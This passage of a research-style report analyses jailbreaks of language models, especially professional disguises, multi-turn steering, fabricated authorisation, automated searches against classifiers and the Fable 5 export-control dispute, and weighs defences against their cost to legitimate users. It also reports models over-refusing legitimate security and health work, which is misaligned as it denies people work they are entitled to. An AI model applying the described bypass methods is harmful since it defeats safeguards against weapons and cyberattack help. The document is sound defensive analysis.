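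Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that many of the most effective techniques "aren't technical at all". He seems to mean that people can use them without knowing machine learning, not that the techniques avoid technical language.

The requests left little room to disguise them as professional work. Outside specialists reviewed the technical half and flagged any request that someone could present as harmless without changing its substance, and the researchers then revised those requests. The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore weak evidence about dual-use requests, where such a disguise is most believable because an honest professional might want the answer. Chemistry and explosives are partial exceptions, because the specialists disagreed more often about whether those requests had legitimate uses.

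### DeepSeek and the limits of direct refusals

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with openly available weights, harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but three generic attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every field.

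One of the three jailbreaks had circulated on social media for use on the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes to apply. Another invented a user with special authorisation and succeeded on 99.6% of requests. An invented authorisation provides only minimal professional context and can be used for any subject. Mentions of authority had the opposite effect in the cyber-defence competition described earlier. This may be because those were passing remarks rather than a fabricated identity, or because the 2024 American models respond differently from a 2026 Chinese one.

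Tailoring the jailbreak to a domain could hardly have improved on those rates. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the jailbreak tax did little to limit what an attacker could get. Because anyone can download the weights, DeepSeek can't patch the copies already in use.

In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek's earlier R1 model, and all 50 worked, according to Fortune (2025).

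### Cisco's multi-turn tests

In May 2026, Cisco, which sells networking and security products, published tests of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It compared attacks in a single message with attacks that adapt over several turns. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported these success rates:

| Model | Single message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
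| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite became harder to attack over several turns, much as some models became more cautious in the staged conversations that Yang and colleagues scripted. Cisco (2026) concludes that single-message results cannot replace testing whole conversations. This is fair, since a buyer who compared only single-message attack success rates would have judged Grok 4.1 Fast and Nova 2 Lite equally safe.

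Cisco's researchers later got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026). Gradual steering is a generic method, though each conversation would have had to suit its subject. The 88% in the article's headline is probably the 88.3% success rate for Grok 4.1 Fast in the May tests, not a rate for biological questions.

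Cisco and FAR.AI set very different standards, so their findings about Claude and ChatGPT can differ without contradicting each other. Cisco's test can show that a safeguard is imperfect by getting some information about biological weapons in one conversation. FAR.AI's threshold requires one attack to succeed on most of the harmful requests in a field, so a model can fail Cisco's test and still pass FAR.AI's.

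### AISI's results by field and over time

Davies's team at AISI found that how hard models were to jailbreak varied widely between companies and over time, as well as between fields, as described earlier. The latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while those from other companies took about five hours. Of two models released six months apart, the older took ten minutes to jailbreak with an attack the team already knew, and the newer took over seven hours.

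Davies attributes this improvement, too, mostly to deliberate investment. In a public attack competition that AISI helped run, more capable models were only slightly more robust. A developer can therefore release a much more capable model whose safeguards are hardly better in the fields where the developer has invested little. Despite the improvement, Davies's team had broken every system it had tested by the time of the talk.

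The UK AISI also tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the adaptive automated search described earlier, on two of the strongest public safeguards, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for GPT-5. AISI reported that, against Anthropic's classifiers, the attack raised the average score on unseen harmful biology questions from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with some basic additional prompting. The search cost about $330.

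That is far below FAR.AI's floor of $14,200, but the two figures measure different things. AISI called the jailbreak universal because it worked on a range of questions outside the set used for the search. Its score of 68% would still miss FAR.AI's threshold. AISI also attacked an earlier set of safeguards. The search took about 660,000 queries, which a developer's monitoring ought to notice even if the price is low. The comparison does show that a high price for finding a fixed attack doesn't imply a high price for an adaptive one.

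The tests so far differ in their subjects and methods, but none compares an attack fitted to a field with a generic one on the same requests:

| Test | Requests | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues, leaderboard | Weapons and cyberattacks | Fixed combinations of generic techniques |
| Struppek and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism | Three fixed generic attacks |
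| Cisco, July 2026 | Biological weapons | Gradual steering |
| UK AISI, Boundary Point Jailbreaking | Biological misuse | Automated search, using a few questions from the field |

### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon soon reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that his access failed at 9:59 pm Washington time that day, less than five hours after Anthropic received the order. The legal news site Mondaq called the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier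 model.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the researchers' report after Anthropic sent her a copy. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes.

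Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she argues that removing this ability would make the model worse at repairing software. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, and she sits on an advisory committee of the department that issued the order. Dozens of other security specialists signed an open letter against the controls, although she said they had not yet read the report.

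Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government had described only a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but that every other model it tried could do the same, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. By then it classed all reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 as minor, its category for techniques that reach only requests in the safety margin.

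Moussouris describes test scripts and Anthropic describes an exploit demonstration, but the two may be more similar than these descriptions suggest. To check that a repair works, a tester often has to run a script that triggers the original flaw. Someone who finds an unrepaired copy of the software could use the same script as part of an attack.

### The government's case

Anthropic says the order didn't explain the national security concern in any detail. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials were reacting to claims by Amazon and another researcher that they had jailbroken Fable 5 within days of its release. The officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too.

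This concern had a reasonable basis. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only safeguards keep the public from using the same abilities through Fable 5. A way around those safeguards could therefore be serious, even if its first demonstration was trivial.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't fully answer the concern. The researchers used known and planted flaws that the weaker models could also find, so the test couldn't show what Fable 5 would have done with harder code. If Fable 5 had been willing to fix any program on request, some of its fixes might have revealed flaws that only a model of its strength could find. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. That may be true of the reported examples, but it doesn't rule out the technique exposing such abilities in other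 cases.

Officials also had reason to be wary of the company's own assessment. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to play down jailbreaks reported by outsiders and judge these reports privately. They criticise the industry in general. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, later found Fable 5 to be one of the two most robust models it tested.

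The order is harder to defend than the worry behind it, because other models that could reportedly do the same work remained available and the order did not cover OpenAI's comparable Daybreak system. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some exports of frontier models may need restricting, told CyberScoop that such decisions require a transparent process with consistent standards.

### How access came back

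Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report, and says it stops that technique more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, found both versions extremely strong. If so, the original bypass was a gap in safeguards that were already strong.

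The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed a licence (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Press accounts differ on why the US lifted the export controls. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* credits the additional safeguards, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* credits a set of security commitments. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. *Anthropic’s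 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects to the technical fix, saying that the new classifier sends routine defensive work to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless coding requests than before.

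### Whether the bypass was a domain-specific jailbreak

The Fable 5 case closely fits part of the definition of a domain-specific jailbreak. The successful request was a routine one for programmers and would have been useless for a question about chemistry or fraud. It also produced help that the safeguards had withheld a moment earlier.

But the researchers did not use the elaborate disguises found in academic studies. They added no jargon, research papers or claims about their profession. The technical setting came from the code, which was the same in both requests. If anything, the wording that worked was plainer than the wording that failed, since "security issues" is a specialist's phrase and asking for code to be fixed is ordinary language. One would expect this result if the safeguard reacted partly to surface wording.

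The phrase "help its safeguards are meant to withhold" is the harder part of the definition to apply. Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block searches for vulnerabilities, so the request did evade them. Yet Anthropic blocks many such requests only as a precaution and regards most of them as harmless. On a strict reading, any request that gets past these precautionary blocks is a jailbreak, even if an honest programmer evades them by accident. Moussouris seems to prefer a looser reading, in which a jailbreak must obtain something harmful and a repaired program doesn't qualify.

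Under the strict reading, a developer can also change what counts as a jailbreak by changing what its safeguards are meant to block. A company that widens its safety margin will have more jailbreaks to report, though its product may be safer. Jailbreak counts are therefore a poor way to compare two companies, or two versions of one model, unless their safeguards aim to block the same things.

The wording alone also cannot show whether a request to fix code is harmful. An owner who wants the code fixed and an attacker who has copied it can send the same request, and the attacker can use the repair to find the flaw. The man in the earlier locksmith example did not mention his neighbour, but a request to fix code may not involve anyone else.

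Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks avoids some of this difficulty by rating how much a technique matters instead of whether it counts as a jailbreak. It has four criteria: how far the technique takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easy it is to discover. On the published evidence, the Fable 5 bypass would probably score low on the first three. It would score high on discoverability, because people who have never heard of jailbreaks ask models to fix code. The same is likely true of other domain-specific jailbreaks that use a profession's everyday requests.

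### Professional disguise in real attacks

The best-known example from a developer's own threat reports is GTG-1002, the hacking operation mentioned earlier. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the attackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be running defensive tests. The pretext was domain-specific because a security firm has a reason to probe computer networks but no obvious reason to ask about nerve agents.

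The case shows that capable attackers use professional disguise outside the laboratory, and that it can contribute to serious harm. How much the disguise contributed is unclear, because the attackers also divided the operation into small tasks. Threat reports cover only the misuse that a developer noticed. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many similar attempts the model refused and how many the developer missed.

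Other reported cases show that people seek harmful help from models, but not that they pose as professionals to get it. Timm and colleagues cite cases of lone attackers using models to plan shootings and bombings, and of a terrorist group using them in its daily operations. Constantin writes that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons after an upgrade in the summer of 2025, and that biologists judged some of the answers dangerously accurate.

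### Why academic papers report much higher rates

Hung and colleagues' Jargon attack succeeded on 93% to 100% of requests to leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on later models from the same companies and found no universal jailbreak. Both results can be right, because the two tests have very little in common:

| | Jargon | FAR.AI's leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Newest OpenAI and Anthropic models | GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 |
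| Requests | 100 on many subjects, mostly not technical | 360 on weapons and cyberattacks |
| Attack | Adapts to replies, with up to 96 scored answers per request | Fixed in advance, with at most a scripted follow-up |
| Success | Any one answer succeeds | One attack succeeds on at least 75% of a field's requests |

Differences in how success is defined could alone produce much of the gap. An attack that works 30% of the time will succeed on about 99% of requests if each request gets 12 independent attempts. If each gets only one, the attack will succeed on about 30% of requests, far short of FAR.AI's threshold.

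Success rates also depend on the subject of the requests. Developers have concentrated their protection on weapons and cyberattacks, but most of the requests in Jargon's test concern other subjects. Academic tests on protected subjects can also give very low success rates. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 answered none of the weapons requests that Galisai and colleagues rewrote in literary styles.

It is also unclear whether Jargon would still work. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either, but it did not try an adaptive attack on any model, so either the different models or the different method could explain why its results differ from Jargon's. The leaderboard is also becoming outdated, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* presents a second update to the model that FAR.AI tested in July.

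Dual-use requests raise compliance rates even on a well-protected model. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test, yet it complied with 60% of the ambiguous cybersecurity questions that Yang and colleagues asked it without a jailbreak. Most people who ask such questions are probably honest, but an attacker who can phrase a harmful project as a series of them may not need to defeat the safeguards that FAR.AI tested.

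## Defences and what they cost legitimate users

A safeguard can examine the question, the answer, the account's history or the user's identity. A domain-specific jailbreak mainly changes the question, so it works best against defences that rely on the question's wording. Making those defences stricter will also block more of the professionals whom the attacker imitates.

### Which defences fail

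Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, investigated which part of a model's defences fails. They divide the defences into four checkpoints. Two examine the request, one for suspicious words and one for harmful intent, and two examine the answer in the same ways. The researchers reworded 81 harmful requests from older test sets using 13 techniques, each aimed at one checkpoint, and sent 3,312 single messages to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

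Claude Sonnet 4 graded each answer as a full refusal, a partial leak, a majority leak or full compliance. The plain ASR counts only full compliance, while the weighted ASR also gives credit for leaks:

weighted ASR = (partial leaks × 1/3 + majority leaks × 2/3 + full compliance) / all answers

The table gives the weighted ASR, with the plain ASR in brackets:

| Target of the rewording | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
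|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 7% (2%) | 7% (2%) | 21% (11%) |
| Words in the request | 10% (3%) | 8% (3%) | 22% (12%) |
| Intent of the request | 62% (7%) | 45% (3%) | 72% (33%) |
| Form of the answer | 87% (61%) | 51% (24%) | 78% (34%) |
| Intent of the answer | 82% (47%) | 80% (39%) | 78% (33%) |

Disguising the words of a request hardly helped, and two of the three techniques of this kind, altering spellings and splitting words up, did slightly worse than direct requests on all three models. Giving the request a respectable purpose, such as research or crime prevention, worked far better. The models seem to detect odd spelling as a trick but have trouble detecting a harmful request that comes with a plausible reason, which a professional disguise supplies.

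Dhahbi and Thimmaraju's results don't establish their conclusion that defences that examine answers are the weakest. The rewordings that asked for a different form of answer also gave a respectable purpose, so their success rates combine two effects, as the paper acknowledges. Asking for a different form of answer added 25 points to the effect of a respectable purpose on GPT-5, but only 6 on each of the other models. The researchers also saw only the final answers, so they couldn't tell whether a separate output filter was running. Running the successful answers through an existing filter would be a more direct test, which they leave to future work.

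The grading also raises doubt, because the judge was given the category of harm but not the original request. It therefore couldn't check whether an answer served the attacker's aim. If a rewording turns a question about committing fraud into one about spotting it, a good answer will describe how frauds work. The judge might count that as a leak, even though a bank's training course could contain the same material. The study included no harmless questions of the same form for comparison.

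### Training on reworded requests

A developer can train the model on disguised harmful requests paired with safe answers. This should help if refusals fail because earlier training covered only blunt wording, and it did help in the small models that Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned on specialist requests. But an attacker can still invent a disguise that the training set lacks.

Hung and colleagues tried this defence against their own Jargon attack. They ran the attack on Qwen3-8B, with three jailbreaking papers as context, and collected about 900 conversations. They kept the safe answers and had another model rewrite the harmful ones. The resulting examples contain academic discussion but omit the dangerous specifics. Fine-tuning on them cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 66% on Qwen3-8B and from 83% to 74% on LLaMA-3-8B.

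These gains are modest. The test used two new papers as context, but its requests came from the same 100 that the researchers had used for training, which made it easier. The attack still succeeded on most requests, even though the models had been trained on safe answers to all of them. The nine-point improvement on LLaMA-3-8B could be due to chance, since the test had only about 100 conversations. Hung and colleagues suggest that more training data would strengthen the defence.

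The fine-tuning barely lowered Qwen3-8B's scores on three tests of general ability. LLaMA-3-8B lost 2 points on MMLU and about 3 on a test of school mathematics. None of these tests includes legitimate questions from safety researchers about jailbreaking papers, so they don't measure whether the training made the models refuse such questions more often.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has applied the same idea on a much larger scale, using a model to write the attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this model learns through self-play, in which an attacker and a defender train against each other. The attacker receives a goal and can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. It earns a reward if the attack succeeds within the rules. As the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another.

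Training against one defender often left the attacker with a single narrow style of attack. The researchers therefore used many defenders, and the attacker learned to probe each one for its weaknesses. Attacks that worked on one defender did not always work on the others. OpenAI used about as much computing power for GPT-Red as for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model, and calls it the largest documented safety training run.

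Most of this training concerned prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file hijack a model that reads them. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 withstood 95.9% of attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, the kind that Ye and colleagues studied, while GPT-5.1 withstood only 5.2%. In a separate exercise based on a public contest, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%.

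A smaller part of the training covered jailbreaks that bypass refusals. The attacker steers an ordinary conversation towards prohibited help, and a grading scheme measures how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible. The system rejects attacks that already contain the harmful content and only ask for a translation or similar change. It also rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible user's conversation. This second rule makes the method promising against domain-specific jailbreaks, because it excludes nonsense strings and leads the attacker to use believable disguises.

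However, Wallace and colleagues give no results for GPT-5.6 on these jailbreaks, and say that GPT-Red had less training on them and on multi-turn attacks. The prompt-injection results are a poor substitute because a model can resist prompt injection by learning that text in a web page has no authority to instruct it. A dual-use request comes from the user, who does have that authority, so the model has to judge whether an answer would be dangerous.

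The effect on legitimate users is also unclear, because the paper lists over-refusal among the things to measure but gives no figure for it. In the prompt-injection tasks, a defender that refuses everything loses reward because it doesn't finish the user's work. In the refusal tasks, as the paper describes them, the defender aims to minimise the harmfulness of its answer, which it could always do by refusing, so other parts of the training have to keep the model helpful.

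### Safe completion

A model can answer in general terms and withhold the dangerous detail, instead of either answering fully or refusing. For example, it might explain how a toxin affects the body but not how to produce it. OpenAI calls this safe completion. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues proposed it in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), arguing that training should focus on whether the answer is safe rather than on classifying the user's intent.

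Posing as a professional gains an attacker less from a model that uses safe completion, because the model should give a real toxicologist and an impostor the same limited answer. Of the models Hung and colleagues tested with the Jargon attack, GPT-5.2, which they say uses safe completion, was the hardest to jailbreak, although the attack still nearly always succeeded. Safe completion may not fully explain that resistance, since OpenAI also screens GPT-5.2's inputs with classifiers.

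GPT-5's results in the four-checkpoint study show how hard safe completion is to judge. When a request gave a respectable purpose, GPT-5 complied fully only 7% of the time, but its weighted ASR was 62%. A majority leak counts for two-thirds of a point, so the remaining 55 points imply that at least 82% of its answers were leaks of some kind. Safe completion would produce many answers that a judge could grade as leaks. They are successes for the defence only if GPT-5 left out the part that an attacker would need.

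A general explanation may be useless to a novice but enough for a trained chemist, who can fill in the rest. An attacker can also ask follow-up questions and piece together the missing detail from several partial answers.

Safe completion gives legitimate specialists less detail, which is often what they asked for. A security engineer who needs a working test may get only advice about testing. Refusal rates don't measure this loss, but Yang and colleagues' results show it. On their 50 high-risk cybersecurity questions, GPT-5.6 Luna often gave limited help, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's results included many blocks by the provider. A user can see a block and look elsewhere, but may not notice that an answer has omitted something.

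### Advice added to the request

Some defences leave the main model unchanged and have another model first interpret the request and advise on a response. *Dynamic Guided and Domain Applicable Safeguards for Enhanced Security* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example for specialist fields. One model summarises what the user wants and looks up the main substance on Wikipedia. Another rephrases the request if it seems unsafe. A third uses the retrieved facts to write advice on how to respond, which the main model receives with the request.

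The lookup addresses a weakness peculiar to technical fields, where a model may fail to connect an unfamiliar name with a known danger. Luo and colleagues tested the system on requests about 150 hazardous chemical and biological agents, and on harmless questions about making 60 safe substances. They compared it with four simpler defences. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, with helpfulness rated from 1 to 5:

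| Defence | ASR, hazardous chemistry and biology | ASR, optimised suffixes | Helpfulness, harmless chemistry and biology | Helpfulness, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3% | 83.0% | 4.80 | 5.00 |
| Paraphrasing the request | 55.0% | 50.0% | 4.72 | 4.95 |
| Reminding the model of its guidelines | 0.7% | 0% | 2.70 | 4.95 |
| Showing it examples of refusals | 0% | 0% | 1.62 | 4.91 |
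| Analysing the user's intent first | 0% | 0% | 1.02 | 1.58 |
| Luo and colleagues' system | 0% | 0% | 4.45 | 4.98 |

Paraphrasing weakened the generic attack but not the specialist requests. An optimised suffix depends on an exact string of characters, which paraphrasing destroys, whereas a chemistry question keeps its dangerous meaning when reworded. The success rate for specialist requests appeared to rise from 45.3% to 55.0% after paraphrasing, but this may be due to chance. On Vicuna-13B, the other model in the study, paraphrasing instead lowered the rate for specialist requests from 53.3% to 43.3% and had no effect on the suffixes.

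A simple reminder stopped nearly all the hazardous requests and had almost no effect on general questions, but it cut the helpfulness score on harmless chemistry and biology questions from 4.80 to 2.70. A developer who tested the reminder only on general questions would have missed this drop. The full system avoided most of it, presumably because the retrieved facts helped it tell safe substances from dangerous ones.

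These results are now mainly of historical interest, because both models are old and the hazardous requests were not disguised as professional ones. The design also has an obvious gap, because the system has little to look up when a request never names the substance. In a test on Vicuna-13B, the written advice apparently had more effect than the retrieved information. Removing the advice raised the ASR on hazardous requests from 1.3% to 36.0%, while removing the retrieved information raised it to 10.0%.

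Hung and colleagues built a similar defence in 2026. They wrote a policy about harmful requests in academic settings and gave it to gpt-oss-safeguard, an open OpenAI model that classifies text using a policy the developer supplies. This model checked each request against the policy and guided the main model to discuss the academic material but withhold harmful specifics.

The safeguard cut Jargon's success rate on Qwen3-8B from 100% to 61%, slightly more than fine-tuning did, but most attacks still succeeded. On LLaMA-3-8B, the added warnings made the model refuse every request, harmful or not. Because the effect varies so much between models, a developer can't assess this kind of safeguard separately from the model it protects.

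### Classifiers built around a written policy

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen a model's inputs and outputs according to a written policy called a constitution. For a field such as chemical weapons, the constitution describes which kinds of content are prohibited and which related kinds are allowed. To train the classifiers, Anthropic uses a language model to generate many examples from the constitution, then varies them by translating them, changing their style and putting them into the form of known jailbreaks.

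Including permitted content in the training data teaches the classifiers to distinguish permitted from prohibited chemistry instead of blocking the whole subject. Anthropic can also update them by changing the policy and generating new examples, without retraining the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time against a guarded one. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation.

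The successor, which Anthropic describes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. Anthropic reports that the system uses about a fortieth of the compute of its baseline exchange classifier and refuses 0.05% of production traffic.

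Technical language can make detection easier for such a classifier, as when virology papers triggered the filters in Hung and colleagues' experiments. The classifier is weaker on material that its policy doesn't cover, such as the jailbreaking papers that reached the same models. UK AISI's automated search also bypassed Anthropic's classifiers without needing a believable professional story.

A low average refusal rate can still mean that a few users are refused often. Suppose that 1% of all requests come from specialists in the fields a classifier covers, and that every extra refusal falls on them. An increase of 0.38 percentage points would then block 38% of their requests, and a refusal rate of 0.05% would block 5%. Real refusals are more spread out than this, but they are still uneven. For example, classifiers blocked many prompts to Claude Opus 5 that were harmless but looked suspicious.

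### Screening answers instead of questions

Output classifiers depend less on the wording of a request than input classifiers do, because they check the answer itself instead of predicting from the question what it will contain. An attacker who poses as a chemist can change every word of the question, but he still needs the real quantities and steps in the reply, and those look much the same whether the question was blunt or professional.

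Checking only the model's answer still depends on wording, because the attacker can also ask the model to disguise the answer, for example by encoding the dangerous part, referring to it indirectly or spreading it over several replies. Some answers are also harmful only in light of the question. "Yes" is harmless by itself, but not if the question was whether a particular mixture would explode. Checking the question and answer together helps with this, but the decision then depends partly on the question's wording again.

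Output screening is hardest when legitimate and harmful answers are identical, as with the repaired code in the Fable 5 dispute. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack might need the same laboratory method, so a strict output filter will block the researcher however carefully she phrases her question.

Screening answers also takes time, and if the classifier checks only complete answers, every user must wait for the whole answer before reading any of it. Checking the text as it appears allows the classifier to stop a harmful answer partway through, but the user may already have read information useful for causing harm.

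### Monitoring across a conversation

A series of requests can reveal a purpose that no single message does. In the earlier hypothetical example, one technically worded question raised the probability of malice from 1% to 4.8%. Three independent signals of the same strength would raise it from 1% to about 56%.

Real signals are rarely independent, however. A toxicologist asks about poisons all day, so her tenth question adds little evidence beyond her first. A useful monitor needs to use signs that distinguish an attacker from a busy specialist, such as repeated attempts to rephrase a refused request. This sign is also imperfect, because a specialist will rephrase a request that was wrongly refused.

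Some models already become more cautious in response to the direction of a conversation, without a separate monitor, as they did in conversations scripted by Yang and colleagues. In a smaller repeat with five models and 20 questions, compliance fell by 39 points, more than twice the drop in the original experiment. When the scripted user said the first result had failed and asked for another version, compliance was only about 3 points higher than without the complaint. The extra caution also affected benign questions, so it was not well targeted.

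The evidence for monitoring accounts over days or weeks is mostly indirect. An automated search like UK AISI's should be easy to spot if all its queries come from one account. But a patient attacker who poses convincingly as a professional might need only a few dozen queries and could spread them over several accounts. Offline monitoring cannot prevent the first harmful answer, though it can stop the attacker from getting another.

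The main drawback of monitoring for legitimate users is reduced privacy. Because the company has to keep their conversations, a security firm may be unable to share a client's unrepaired flaws.

### Verified access for professionals

An identity check need not depend on how a request is worded. The developer confirms who a user is before the conversation begins, then gives approved users a model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's trusted-access programme and Anthropic's limited release of Mythos 5 both work broadly this way.

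Anyone can type that they have permission to test a network, and models may reject the claim even when it is true. An approved account lets defenders prove their role without relying on a typed claim. Verification would also have let the developer check the GTG-1002 attackers' claim to work for security firms.

An identity check doesn't establish what someone intends to do. A qualified penetration tester can still attack a network whose owner never hired him. Criminals can steal an approved account or bribe its owner, and a government can set up a real company to get approved. Approved accounts are also more valuable to steal because they have fewer restrictions. Developers still need to screen outputs and monitor approved users, perhaps with higher thresholds.

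The burden falls mainly on people without an institution behind them. A large security company can sign a contract and prove its identity fairly easily, but a student, freelance researcher or volunteer open-source maintainer with the same legitimate need may have nothing official to show. Access rules can also exclude people for reasons unrelated to misuse, as the nationality rule did in the Fable 5 dispute. Verified access doesn't reduce over-refusal for these users unless the developer finds other ways to check them.

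### How often safeguards refuse legitimate work

The best evidence on defensive security work is still *Defensive Refusal Bias*, which examined a cyber-defence competition and found that models refused 12.2% of legitimate requests. Defenders rarely need just one answer. If refusals were independent, someone who made ten requests while responding to an attack would have a 73% chance of at least one refusal, and the attack could continue while they rephrased the request.

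More recent results are better for clearly harmless questions. Yang and colleagues tested eight models, which answered such questions in 397 of 400 cases even after a fabricated conversation history in which the assistant had refused. That kind of history did make the models much less willing to answer ambiguous questions, so one wrongful refusal may make the next more likely, but mainly for users whose work already looks suspicious. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the competition involved older models and real defenders under pressure.

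Safeguards also reportedly blocked health researchers during a hantavirus outbreak. One episode isn't enough to estimate a refusal rate, but it shows how the harm from over-refusal can change with events. During an outbreak, many more doctors and researchers have reason to ask about the virus, while the number of would-be attackers probably stays about the same. Each question is then less likely to be malicious, and a wrongful refusal does more harm. A classifier with a fixed threshold doesn't adjust for either change.

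A developer can reduce the disruption to legitimate users by offering an alternative to refusal. Anthropic, for example, passes Fable 5's blocked requests to an older model. This helps if the older model is good enough for the task, but a defender facing a capable attacker may need the stronger one.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with its leaderboard in July 2026. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the Standard defines a set of attacks that any frontier model should withstand. FAR.AI based it entirely on defences that at least some developers already use, so a company can't easily argue that the requirements are impractical. The first version covers popular jailbreak techniques and systematic ways of combining them.

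FAR.AI describes the Standard as a minimum. A model that fails it has weaknesses that other developers have already learned to fix, but passing does not rule out vulnerability to attacks the Standard leaves out. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the Standard when they buy AI systems, use it to decide which models need closer testing, or refer to it in international agreements.

Popular jailbreak techniques are mostly generic, so withstanding them would be only weak evidence that a model resists a jailbreak tailored to one profession. Requiring a model to withstand attacks also doesn't by itself protect legitimate users, because a model that refused every technical question would pass easily. A developer could easily come close to that, since Luo and colleagues found that a reminder stopped the attacks but badly damaged help with harmless chemistry. A buyer would therefore also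 need to limit how often the model refuses genuine questions from each profession that will use it.
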